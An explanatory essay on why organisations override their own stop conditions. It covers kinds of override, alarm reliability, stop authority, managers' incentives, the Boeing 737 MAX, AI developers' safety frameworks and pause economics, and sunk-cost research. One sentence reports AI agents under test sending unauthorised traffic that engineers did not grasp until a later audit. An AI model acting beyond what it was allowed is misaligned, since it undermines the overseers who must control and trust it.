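# Why organisations override their own stop conditions, and what has been done to prevent it

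## What a stop condition is and how it can be overridden

A stop condition is an observation or limit, written down in advance, at which people are supposed to halt an activity. Suppose a company is running a new pump on a test rig. The test plan requires staff to shut the pump off if the main bearing goes above 120°C, and not to run it again until an engineer has opened the housing and looked inside. A customer is coming on Friday to see the results of a completed fifty-hour test. On Wednesday afternoon, at hour forty, the display reads 123°C. The pump sounds normal, the sensor has read high before, and opening the housing takes two days.

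If the pump keeps running, the company has overridden its own stop condition. "Override" here means continuing by any means once the condition is met, including an orderly process with a form and a signature. People who launch rockets, fly airliners, drill for oil and run reactors all work under stop conditions. Many of the companies that build the most capable AI models have also done so since 2023.

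### The five parts of a stop

Five things have to work for the pump to stop and stay stopped. The sensor has to produce a signal. Somebody has to interpret 123°C as a hot bearing and not as a bad sensor. Somebody with the authority to halt the test has to decide to do it. The current then has to go off, which needs a working switch. Finally, there has to be a rule for restarting. Otherwise the operator can let the bearing cool for an hour and restart the pump with the same fault.

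A stop can fail well before anyone reaches a decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 engineers at the AI developer OpenAI saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents being tested, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

For nuclear reactors in the United States, federal law covers all five parts. *Technical specifications*, a rule in the government's online eCFR, requires each operating licence to set safety limits on the process variables that are important for keeping radioactive material behind its barriers. To keep the signal reliable, the operator must test and calibrate the equipment. Any automatic protective device on a variable with a safety limit must be set to act early enough to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the limit. If the reactor exceeds the limit, the operator must shut it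 down, whether or not the excess seems serious. The operator must then notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, find the cause and record what it did about it. The company does not control the last of the five parts, because the reactor may not start up again until the Commission authorises it.

### Six ways of carrying on

There are six kinds of override, and they act on different parts of the stop.

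| Override | On the test rig | Part it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | The operator sees 123°C and does nothing | The decision, which nobody makes |
| Reinterpreting | "That sensor always reads high" | The interpretation |
| Waiving | The test manager signs a permission to finish the run | The decision |
| Moving the limit | A new version of the plan says 130°C | The signal, since 123°C no longer counts as one |
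| Delaying | "We'll shut it off at the end of the shift" | The physical act |
| Disabling the device | Someone bypasses the automatic cut-out, or unplugs the sensor | The physical act, or the signal |

The restart rule has no row of its own because people can get round it in any of these ways. They can waive the inspection, put it off until after Friday, or decide that looking through the inspection port counts as opening the housing.

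The six ways of overriding a stop condition leave different traces. A waiver has a name and a date on it, and a moved limit has at least a revision number, but reinterpretation may leave no record. The people doing it usually don't think they are overriding anything, because if the sensor is wrong, the bearing never reached 120°C and the condition was never met. Sometimes they are right about the sensor. Unless someone checks it, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company has a faulty sensor or a habit of dismissing valid readings.

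Different kinds of override can also combine in a series of steps, each of which looks small compared with the one before. On Wednesday the team blames the sensor. On Thursday the reading is 126°C, and the manager signs a waiver that lasts until the customer has gone. The following week, somebody points out that the pump ran well at 126°C and proposes a limit of 130°C.

Continuing under an alternative that was already in the plan is different from waiving a stop condition. US reactor licences also list the lowest level of equipment performance needed for safe running, and when a reactor falls below it, the operator must either shut down or take a remedial action that the licence already permits. That action was chosen before any reactor's operation depended on the decision. It would be a waiver if the operator came up with the action on the day.

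### Missed stops and false stops

A stop condition can lead to a missed stop, where work continues when it should have halted, or a false stop, where work halts when it was safe to continue. With a given sensor, reducing one kind of error increases the other. If the company sets the bearing limit at 90°C, it will rarely wreck a pump, but it will open many healthy bearing housings.

False stops are a bigger problem than they seem, for an arithmetical reason that Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, set out. What matters to the person hearing an alarm is the chance that this alarm is true. Write b for how often the danger is really present, h for the share of real dangers the alarm catches, and f for the share of safe occasions on which it goes off anyway. Then

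chance that an alarm is true = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b)).

Suppose the alarm catches 99% of dangerous runs and goes off on only 1% of safe ones, and suppose one run in a thousand is dangerous. In 100,000 runs there will be 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms will be true. The percentage is low because the danger is rare, as dangers covered by stop conditions generally are, not because the alarm is faulty.

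People respond less often to an alarm that is usually false. In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies while an alarm flagged containers of product as faulty. When one alarm in ten was true, the students ended up responding to about 16% of them. When seven or nine in ten were true, they responded to almost all. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten.

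The students were not being careless. They had no way to check an alarm, so ignoring one that was mostly false gave them the most correct answers. The scoring also deducted the same two points for a missed fault as for a false response. With a pressure vessel, a missed stop can do far more harm than a false one. If it does a thousand times as much, responding to every alarm can be sensible even if nine in ten are false. But each false stop immediately takes time and effort from the person who answers the alarms, who may go a whole career without encountering a true one.

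In the second laboratory experiment, letting the students check the underlying data before responding made them much less likely to ignore alarms. The improvement remained when checking took more work, although giving the students an additional task affected how they responded.

Evidence from real work is more reassuring than the student data. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records of 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. About 47% of the alerts were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore the true ones or answer them late, and they had often acted before the alert sounded. Controllers can check an alert against their radar picture, which may explain most of this result. The alerts' accuracy probably also helps, since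 an alert that is right half the time is far easier to believe than one that is right a tenth of the time.

So a limit that trips too often is likely to lose people's trust if they cannot check whether the alarms are real. But checking also gives them a chance to reinterpret an alarm. An operator who can check what triggered it may find that it is false, but under deadline pressure he can also persuade himself that a real alarm is false.

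### Advice, authority and doubt

AI developers put their stop conditions in documents called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable current models. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon. It also names the safeguards that a model at each level requires, mainly against theft and misuse. In most cases it commits the developer to hold back the model, or pause its development, if the safeguards are not ready. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with published policies of this type (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Developers test what a model can do to judge whether it has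 reached a threshold, but the results are seldom clear-cut. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, observes that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. xAI is among the few developers with a number in its policy. One of its criteria for release is that a model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Under policies without such numbers, a great deal depends on who interprets the results.

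Stop authority is the power to stop an activity, such as running a pump on a test rig, without first persuading someone else. It differs from being able to say that the pump ought to stop, which anyone on the rig can do. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply this distinction to AI laboratories by asking who can stop the training or release of a model, as opposed to recommending a stop or asking for a delay. They base this on the poll before a rocket launch, in which every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. By contrast, under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, an internal advisory group can find that the safeguards are inadequate and recommend better ones, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and may accept whatever risk is left.

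Formal authority to order a stop may also mean little in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact", which seems right. An untested shutdown mechanism may not work, and a technician who uses it may be moved to other duties for doing so.

When nobody knows whether it is safe to continue, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. At 123°C, no one at the rig can tell whether the bearing is failing. If the people who want to continue must prove that the bearing is sound, the pump stops, because they cannot do so without opening the housing. If the people who want to stop must prove that it is failing, the pump runs, because they cannot prove that either. In testimony printed in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, engineers who had argued against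 the fatal launch of 1986 described having to prove that it was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice.

The documents that govern AI developers differ on when a developer must stop. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, commit to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Microsoft's framework promises a pause if the company identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Under that wording, a test that finds no risk does not trigger a pause, even if the test was poor. Microsoft has also signed the Code, so both commitments apply to it. Even under the Code, however, the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable.

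Some developers have acted cautiously when unsure whether a model was dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies still released the models with these safeguards instead of halting.

### When the limit is wrong

An override is sometimes justified. Whoever wrote 120°C into the test plan may have copied it from an older pump with a different bearing, and an organisation needs to be able to correct such a limit. Stopping can also be more dangerous than continuing. The US rule for plants that reprocess nuclear fuel requires a shutdown or other corrective action when the plant exceeds a safety limit, unless this would reduce the margin of safety further.

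A reasoned revision and a pressured one can produce the same sentence in the same document. They differ mostly in how the change came about. It matters who asked for it, whether that person was responsible for the schedule, whether the request came before or after the reading, and what people have learned since they set the limit. There is more reason to trust a new limit of 130°C if it comes from the bearing's manufacturer, backed by tests and dated last spring, than if the test manager proposes it on Wednesday evening because the pump hasn't broken yet. Forty hours of survival is some evidence for the higher limit, but a bearing that fails at hour forty-five would also have lasted that long.

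Objecting that a limit is being changed at the last minute is less persuasive when the change makes the limit stricter. The Rogers Commission records that, before Challenger flew, a NASA manager complained that the engineers were proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of launch. They were, but a stricter criterion made it harder to launch on time, so the deadline can hardly have been their reason for proposing it.

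NASA's hydrogen limit for its Artemis moon rocket is a good case for testing the questions because the agency loosened it considerably. The old limit on the concentration of leaked hydrogen around the fuelling connection was 4%, a conservative rule held over from the Space Shuttle, according to Ars Technica's *NASA has a new problem to fix before the next Artemis II countdown test* (2026). NASA raised it to 16% after the uncrewed Artemis I mission. The answer to who wanted the change is not especially favourable to NASA, which had an obvious interest in a looser rule after calling off a launch attempt in September 2022 because of a persistent leak in the same equipment. The other two answers are better. NASA made the change between missions, with no fuelled rocket waiting on the pad, and it had new evidence. According to the magazine Aerospace America, the launch director told reporters that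 an outside test agency had released hydrogen to see when it would ignite, and that it would not ignite at 16%.

NASA then kept to the new limit under deadline pressure. In February 2026 it fuelled the rocket for a practice countdown, hoping to send four astronauts around the Moon within days. When the leak reached 16%, the team stopped and reversed the flow of hydrogen, according to Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026). The countdown halted that night with five minutes and fifteen seconds to go because the leak had exceeded the limit, and NASA postponed the launch until March at the earliest.

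Meta's AI framework is harder to classify. If a model appears to make a catastrophic scenario possible, Meta will pause development and investigate whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds some, according to the text METR reproduces, it will add the new scenarios to the framework and reassess the model to decide which risk threshold applies. The pause and the requirement to look for actual barriers count in the framework's favour. But Meta would be revising its own framework after a warning, while its own model was on hold.

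## Why the person who decides often gains by continuing

The test manager who proposes a higher limit on Wednesday evening may believe that the bearing is sound, but he also stands to gain if the pump keeps running. He will get some credit if the test is completed on Friday, whereas if the pump breaks up, most of the harm will fall on the company, the customer and anyone nearby. Some simple algebra shows how far his interests can differ from his employer's, even when they agree completely about the danger.

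### A model of the decision

Suppose that stopping forgoes a benefit B, and that continuing brings B but carries a probability p of a loss L. On average, continuing is worth B − pL to the organisation and stopping is worth nothing. The organisation should therefore stop when

p > B / L.

The manager faces different amounts. He receives a share s of the benefit, bears a share t of the loss, and pays a personal penalty k if he stops. Continuing is worth sB − ptL to him and stopping is worth −k, so he gains by stopping only when

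p > (sB + k) / (tL).

If continuing would earn an organisation $10 million but could cause a $1 billion loss, the organisation should stop once the chance of disaster passes 1%. Suppose its manager would receive 1% of the benefit ($100,000), bear 0.1% of the loss ($1 million), and lose $50,000 by stopping. The manager would still expect to gain by continuing until the chance of disaster reached 15%, which is $150,000 divided by $1 million.

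When the risk is between 1% and 15%, the manager does better by continuing, even though the organisation needs him to stop. At a 5% risk, for example, continuing costs the organisation $40 million on average, but the manager expects to make $50,000 by continuing and to lose $50,000 by stopping. He can therefore prefer to continue without being reckless or misreading the evidence.

In practice, s stands for bonuses, commissions, shares and the promotion that follows a project delivered on time. The manager's share of the loss, t, is small because he can lose his job and reputation but cannot pay for a wrecked refinery. Suppose he can lose at most $1 million. If the possible disaster grows from $1 billion to $10 billion, the organisation's threshold falls to 0.1% while his stays at 15%, so the gap is widest for the largest disasters. Companies are in a similar position towards the public, because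 limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much harm the company does.

The penalty k is mostly blame for a false stop. If the risk of disaster is 5%, nineteen stops out of twenty will turn out to be unnecessary. In the twentieth, the manager has averted a disaster but often can't prove it, because nothing happened, while everyone can see the delay and what it cost. Inspecting the equipment after the stop helps, because if the engineer finds a cracked bearing, the manager gets credit instead of blame.

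A company could address the gap by changing the manager's incentives. Removing the penalty for stopping lowers his threshold from 15% to 10%, and removing his share of the benefit instead lowers it to 5%. Removing both lowers it to zero, which is too low because he would then stop at the slightest risk. With no penalty for stopping, his threshold matches the organisation's only if his share of the loss equals his share of the benefit.

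The model assumes that everybody knows p, but the manager often supplies the estimate and has a reason to make it low. It also assumes that he cares only about his own payoff, although most managers would hate to kill anyone and some would face prosecution. It ignores sunk costs, which should not affect either threshold but do affect people. Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because pilots sometimes continue landings they should abandon even though they risk their own lives.

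### Paying for what is easy to measure

A company can easily tell whether a test finished on Friday, but rarely whether a manager's caution prevented an accident. This makes it hard to apply the obvious remedy of paying managers for safety as well as for delivery. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do when it can measure some parts of a job much better than others.

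In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides his effort among several tasks. The employer sees only noisy signals of that effort, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each signal. In the main version, how hard the worker finds the job depends only on the total attention he gives to all his tasks, so a higher rate for one task draws attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no performance pay, even when the employer has a good measure of one task and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on any other task that would take attention away from it.

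For example, paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores encourages them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the test answers, hoping to improve her own performance rating.

A bonus for the fifty-hour run on the pump rig rewards the manager only for the hours completed, because the care taken can't be counted. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. The second method looks more practical for stop conditions, because a company can stop paying a bonus for finishing by Friday but can't calculate one for accidents that never happened.

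They also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and give strong incentives only to the person in the first job. This is a theoretical argument for keeping safety decisions away from people whose pay depends on delivery. They derive the result mathematically, and the field evidence they cite is that electronics firms tend to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, when some of the work is hard to measure.

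### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX, an update of its 737, to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The fullest account of the pressures inside Boeing is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reports that the committee's Republican leaders called the report partisan and said it went beyond what other reviews had found. But many of its details come from Boeing's own emails and contracts, and these are harder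 to dismiss than the report's conclusions.

In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract agreeing to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every 737 MAX it delivered if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The contract made any safety finding that pointed towards more training very expensive for Boeing, although it did not pay the company to ignore an order to halt.

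In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. This result was the programme's closest equivalent to the 123°C reading. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or its customers about the result, and Boeing replied that it had no obligation to share the documents recording it. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Managers also rejected an additional airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

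Some people at Boeing received the kind of reward that s represents. The company gave the MAX's chief project engineer stock options after the first flight in 2016 for keeping to the schedule. It also gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop training that needed no simulator. The chief technical pilot, who had been talking airlines out of simulator sessions, told a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

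The contract may have had less influence than its size suggests. The two most senior people on the programme told investigators that they had taken no part in negotiating it and were largely unaware of it. But the chief engineer called avoiding simulator training a "design objective", and people who have never seen the contract can come under the same pressure through an objective like that.

A Boeing survey offers evidence of the penalty for stopping. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf, although Boeing still pays them. Boeing surveyed this group in November 2016, and more than 520 people took part. Of those who replied, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, answered that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure, and that competition "never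 takes priority over safety". Boeing's chief engineer added that the company trained managers in how to treat these staff, and that the FAA had audited and agreed with its response to the survey. The survey measured what people felt, so it can't be used to work out how many of them approved something they would otherwise have refused.

One manager did ask for a halt, in the summer of 2018. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that assembled the MAX, told the head of the 737 programme that the military would stop production over safety problems like those he was seeing. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation. Boeing did not slow the line until April 2019, after both crashes. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash.

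After the Lion Air crash, the FAA sent pilots an emergency directive on how to respond to a malfunction. In December 2018, its engineers estimated that without a change to the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019.

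The estimate of 15 crashes covered 4,800 aircraft over thirty years, but only a few hundred were in service. Spread evenly, that is one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. At that rate, about 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would have had roughly a 2% chance of another crash. Someone who believed that figure might have thought the wait tolerable, though it is hard to defend when a typical flight carries well over a hundred people. The figure was probably much too low. The House committee considered the assumption about pilots far too generous, given how long Boeing's test pilot had taken, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash came only three months after an FAA review board had examined the estimate.

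The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, told the committee that in December the agency had not really known the root cause of the first crash. He later wrote that the agency had known at the time that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, and had already decided to require a redesign. Its head of safety, Ali Bahrami, defended relying on crews in the interim by saying that pilots are part of the system. He said he was unfamiliar with the details of the risk estimate, and the committee could not establish which senior officials had known about it.

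The United States did not immediately ground the aircraft even after the second crash. By 12 March 2019, China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries were refusing to let it fly, but the FAA announced that day that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to stop the flights. The FAA grounded the MAX the next day, after Boeing showed it similarities between the two flights and physical evidence from the crash site.

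The model explains Boeing's conduct better than the FAA's. FAA officials received no share of the sales, though they might well have expected blame for needlessly grounding a best-selling aircraft. The committee also argues that Boeing had too much influence over the FAA's managers. In a draft internal survey, many of the agency's safety staff said their leaders were too concerned with the industry's business aims, though this too is evidence about perceptions.

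Responding to the House report, Boeing (2020) said it had cooperated fully and adopted many of the recommendations from reviews of the MAX. Levin quotes the company as saying it had learned "many hard lessons" from the accidents and from its own mistakes. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that the FAA said its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs" but that it welcomed the scrutiny.

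### Shares, computing contracts and a flotation

AI developers face versions of all these pressures. There are estimates of some of the sums involved, but the effect on decisions to stop is still disputed.

Many employees of AI companies receive part of their pay as shares, which would probably lose value if the company stopped developing more capable AI models. This looks like a large s in the model. But shares also fall after a disaster, so a shareholder bears the same proportion of the company's losses as of its gains, which makes shares better in that respect than a bonus for releasing an AI model on time. Shares give poor protection against losses that exceed the company's value or fall on outsiders, and the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks are supposed to prevent would cause both kinds of loss.

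Leaders may also avoid a pause because they fear losing staff. If a developer paused suddenly, the researchers who build its most capable models would lose their projects, much of the value of their shares, and perhaps their jobs. They could threaten to leave for a rival, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. A pause would also achieve less if the researchers then did the same work elsewhere. Such a threat is plausible, but the OpenAI case is weak evidence for it because the staff were defending their chief executive, not resisting a pause. Some employees joined a developer because they worry about safety, and a broken promise to stop might anger them more than a pause would.

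A company could prepare for this by warning staff early and assigning each of them a project to move to during a pause. It could also pay more of their salary in cash, or buy back some of their shares. An early version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to managing its plans and finances to support a pause, while customers kept access to its existing models.

A computing contract can make it more expensive for a developer to stop. Suppose a developer would earn $100 million a month from a new model and spend $70 million a month on the computing it needs. If it can cancel the computing, each month of delay costs it $30 million. If it has signed a contract to pay regardless, each month of delay costs it the full $100 million. The contract more than triples both the loss from stopping and the level of risk at which stopping makes financial sense.

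Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. They conclude that the capital behind the developers will prevent them from slowing down. This conclusion is too strong, because a developer that pauses training can use the same chips to serve existing customers or for safety research, so part of the money still earns something. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not calculate how much, which depends on the contracts and the length of the pause.

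Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Rosenbacke and colleagues noted in October 2026. Shareholders of a very valuable company would lose a lot in a disaster, but far less than the rest of society. Suppose the company is worth $1.75 trillion, a pause would cost it $50 billion, and a disaster would wipe out its whole value. Shareholders then gain by pausing only if the chance of that disaster exceeds about 2.9%. If the same disaster would do $100 trillion of damage in total, society as a whole gains by pausing once the chance exceeds 0.05%.

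Going public also gives a company a share price that would react within minutes to news of a pause, which may make leaders more reluctant to announce one. But it can raise money to support the company during a pause, and employees who are free to sell their shares can reduce their own stake in continuing. These claims are based on reasoning rather than measurements.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could make it harder for investors to overrule a pause. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of the board. The trust is meant to make directors weigh the company's public mission as well as its profits. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces what they personally gain by continuing, although people who plan to give their shares away may still care a good deal about the price.

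## Sunk costs and escalation of commitment

The payoff model leaves out money that an organisation has already spent, because that money is gone whether the work stops or continues. Economists call this a sunk cost, a term that also covers time and effort that no decision can recover. People still often let sunk costs influence their decisions. When they respond to evidence of failure by putting more into the same course of action, psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

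Suppose a company has spent $9 million developing a new pump and needs another $1 million to finish it. A competitor then launches a better one, and the company expects its own pump to earn only $600,000. It will lose $9.4 million in total if it finishes the pump and $9 million if it stops. Finishing would leave it $400,000 worse off than stopping, no matter how much it had already spent.

Ignoring sunk costs can also mean continuing a project. If the finished pump would earn $3 million, the company should finish it, even though the project as a whole will lose $7 million. Abandoning it because of the overall loss would forgo the $2 million left after paying to finish the pump.

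### Responsibility, theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft

Staw ran the best-known experiment on escalation, reported in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). He asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to make investment decisions for an imaginary company. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for development, and the other half read that someone else had chosen. All then saw the next five years' results, in which the chosen division either recovered or kept losing money. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

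Students who had themselves picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the chosen division received between $8 million and $10 million. Staw concluded that people put money into their own failed choices to justify them. His result is a standard argument for having someone new make the later decision. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) found conditional support for this remedy.

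The company in Staw's experiment had spent the same $10 million in every condition, so his result concerns responsibility, not the size of the sunk cost. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied the amount paid. They sold season tickets to the first 60 people who came to the Ohio University theatre's ticket window, randomly assigning buyers to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. They left out six people who were buying as couples. Every ticket gave the same access, but over the first five plays the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 in the $2-discount group and 3.29 in the $7-discount group.

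This experiment is weaker than its reputation suggests. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays, and price had no significant effect over the whole season. Even the early differences were significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Oddly, a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 one.

Arkes and Blumer found a much larger difference when they asked students about developing an aircraft that radar can't detect. Some students imagined that their company had spent most of a $10 million budget and finished 90% of the work when a rival launched a faster and cheaper model. Of these 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money. Others were asked whether they would use their last $1 million to start developing such an aircraft, against the same rival, and only 10 out of 60 said they would.

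People were also more optimistic about a project when money had already been spent on it. Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate the aircraft's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among those told the project was nearly finished and 34% among those told they would be starting it. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or whether deciding to continue made them optimistic.

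Their explanation is that people do not want to appear wasteful, and stopping means admitting that the earlier money was wasted. They also draw on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses, in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Someone who has already lost $9 million hardly feels the loss of another million but badly wants to win some of the money back, so a long shot looks attractive. Learning about sunk costs doesn't seem to help much. In another of the experiments, about a third of students chose the less enjoyable of two ski trips when they had paid more for it, and the proportion was no lower in an economics class that had covered sunk costs that term.

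### Money spent and work nearly done

In the aircraft question, the company that had spent most of its budget had also done most of the work, so the students may have wanted to finish the project regardless of the money spent. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied spending and completion independently. In their second experiment, 226 business students read about a project facing a superior competitor and gave the likelihood, in per cent, that they would approve the next $1 million.

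| Already spent | 10% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40.4 | 58.8 |
| $9 million | 38.7 | 58.0 |

A ninefold increase in past spending made no difference to the likelihood of further spending, while being nearly finished raised it by almost 20 percentage points. The first experiment, with 582 students, gave a similar result for willingness to spend the next $1 million. The second experiment also told some students that they had made the original investment and others that they were newly hired consultants. This had no significant effect either, which counts against Staw's claim that people commit more to a failing project when they are responsible for the original decision.

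Five years later, Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, repeated the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They again found strong support for this "completion effect" and no typical sunk cost effect. Conlon and Garland suggest that people begin a project to make money, but near the end their goal becomes completing it, whether or not it will make any.

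Being close to the end is often a good reason to continue, because less work usually remains, but not when the finished product is no longer worth having. On the test rig, the manager at hour forty of fifty has a reasonable argument for continuing if shutting down means starting the test again, since he would then have to run fifty more hours instead of ten. But he can't infer that the bearing is sound from having only ten hours left.

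### When the prize is very large

A person who ignores sunk costs can still keep a failing project alive if success would be valuable enough. Suppose a research programme costs $10 million a year and would be worth $2 billion if it worked. Its director thinks there is a 50% chance that the idea is possible and, if it is, a 2% chance of success each year. The first year is worth funding because its expected return is $20 million. After ten years of failure, the director should still put the chance that the idea is possible at about 45%, because even a possible idea would usually fail for that long. Another year then has an expected return of about $18 million. On these figures, the expected return stays above the yearly cost until the programme has failed for more than fifty years.

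The calculation leaves out past spending, but it depends on guesses about the size of the prize and the yearly chance of success, which usually come from people who believe in the project. If bad results halve the estimated chance, someone can get the original answer back by doubling their estimate of the prize.

In Schmidt's (1996) dissertation on new-product development, 285 business people received identical feedback about a product but were more willing to continue with it when it was highly innovative. That may be partly sensible, because poor early results can be weaker evidence about a new product than about a familiar one. A large expected benefit is more troubling when the activity is dangerous, because it raises the risk that seems worth taking. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, raising the expected benefit from $10 million to $100 million raises the chance of disaster at which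 the organisation would stop from 1% to 10%.

### How strong the evidence is

Sunk costs have a moderate effect on average. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined about 100 comparisons from research between 1976 and 2013. People with higher sunk costs were more inclined to stay with what they had paid for, by about 0.50 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from a high-cost group would be more inclined to continue than one from a low-cost group about 64% of the time. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations for continuing a project and 0.58 for using something already paid for, but this difference could be due to chance.

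Individual results varied widely, and a few showed the opposite effect. Knowing economics made no reliable difference. Studies that did not control for other influences found, if anything, somewhat smaller effects, which is weak evidence against the idea that completion explains the whole effect.

Some of the null results come from settings with real consequences. Roth and colleagues describe a computer treasure hunt, run by Friedman and colleagues in 2007, in which players paid to sail to an island and then decided how long to dig there. Most ignored the cost of the voyage. In a large field experiment in Zambia, households that paid more for a water purifier did not use it more. The treasure hunters could learn from making the same kind of decision many times, but few managers get that much practice at abandoning projects.

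Staw's responsibility effect has a poorer record. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave his scenario to Polish speakers and analysed responses from 365 of them. They found no escalation, as participants put more money into whichever division looked more promising. However, they left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down a justification for their first choice, which might matter if self-justification causes escalation. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, a preregistered study from 2025, found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves,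 and when the news came with a financial loss.

People facing a stop condition have often invested time and effort, but sunk-cost effects are less well established for these than for money. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) largely reproduced earlier findings about money but had less success with those about time. Bogdanov (2026) notes that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce a reported effect of mental effort.

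Sunk cost is probably only one of several causes of escalation. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, combined more than 35 years of research on these causes. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online essay that doubts much of the literature, interprets their results as a mixture of behaviours, including protecting one's image and continuing for lack of information or alternatives. Only some of these are errors of reasoning.

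### When it is reasonable to carry on

Past spending is irrelevant as a cost, but it can be evidence about a project's prospects. Arkes and Blumer discuss someone who has waited a long time for a bus and wonders whether to take a taxi. If buses come every thirty minutes and he has waited twenty, the next is at most ten minutes away, so his wait is a reason to stay. If buses arrive at random, his wait has no bearing on how much longer the next one will take. If the service may have shut down for the night, a long wait is a reason to leave. In an economic analysis quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, McAfee and colleagues argue that past investment in a project is uninformative only in the special case where the chance of success never changes as spending continues.

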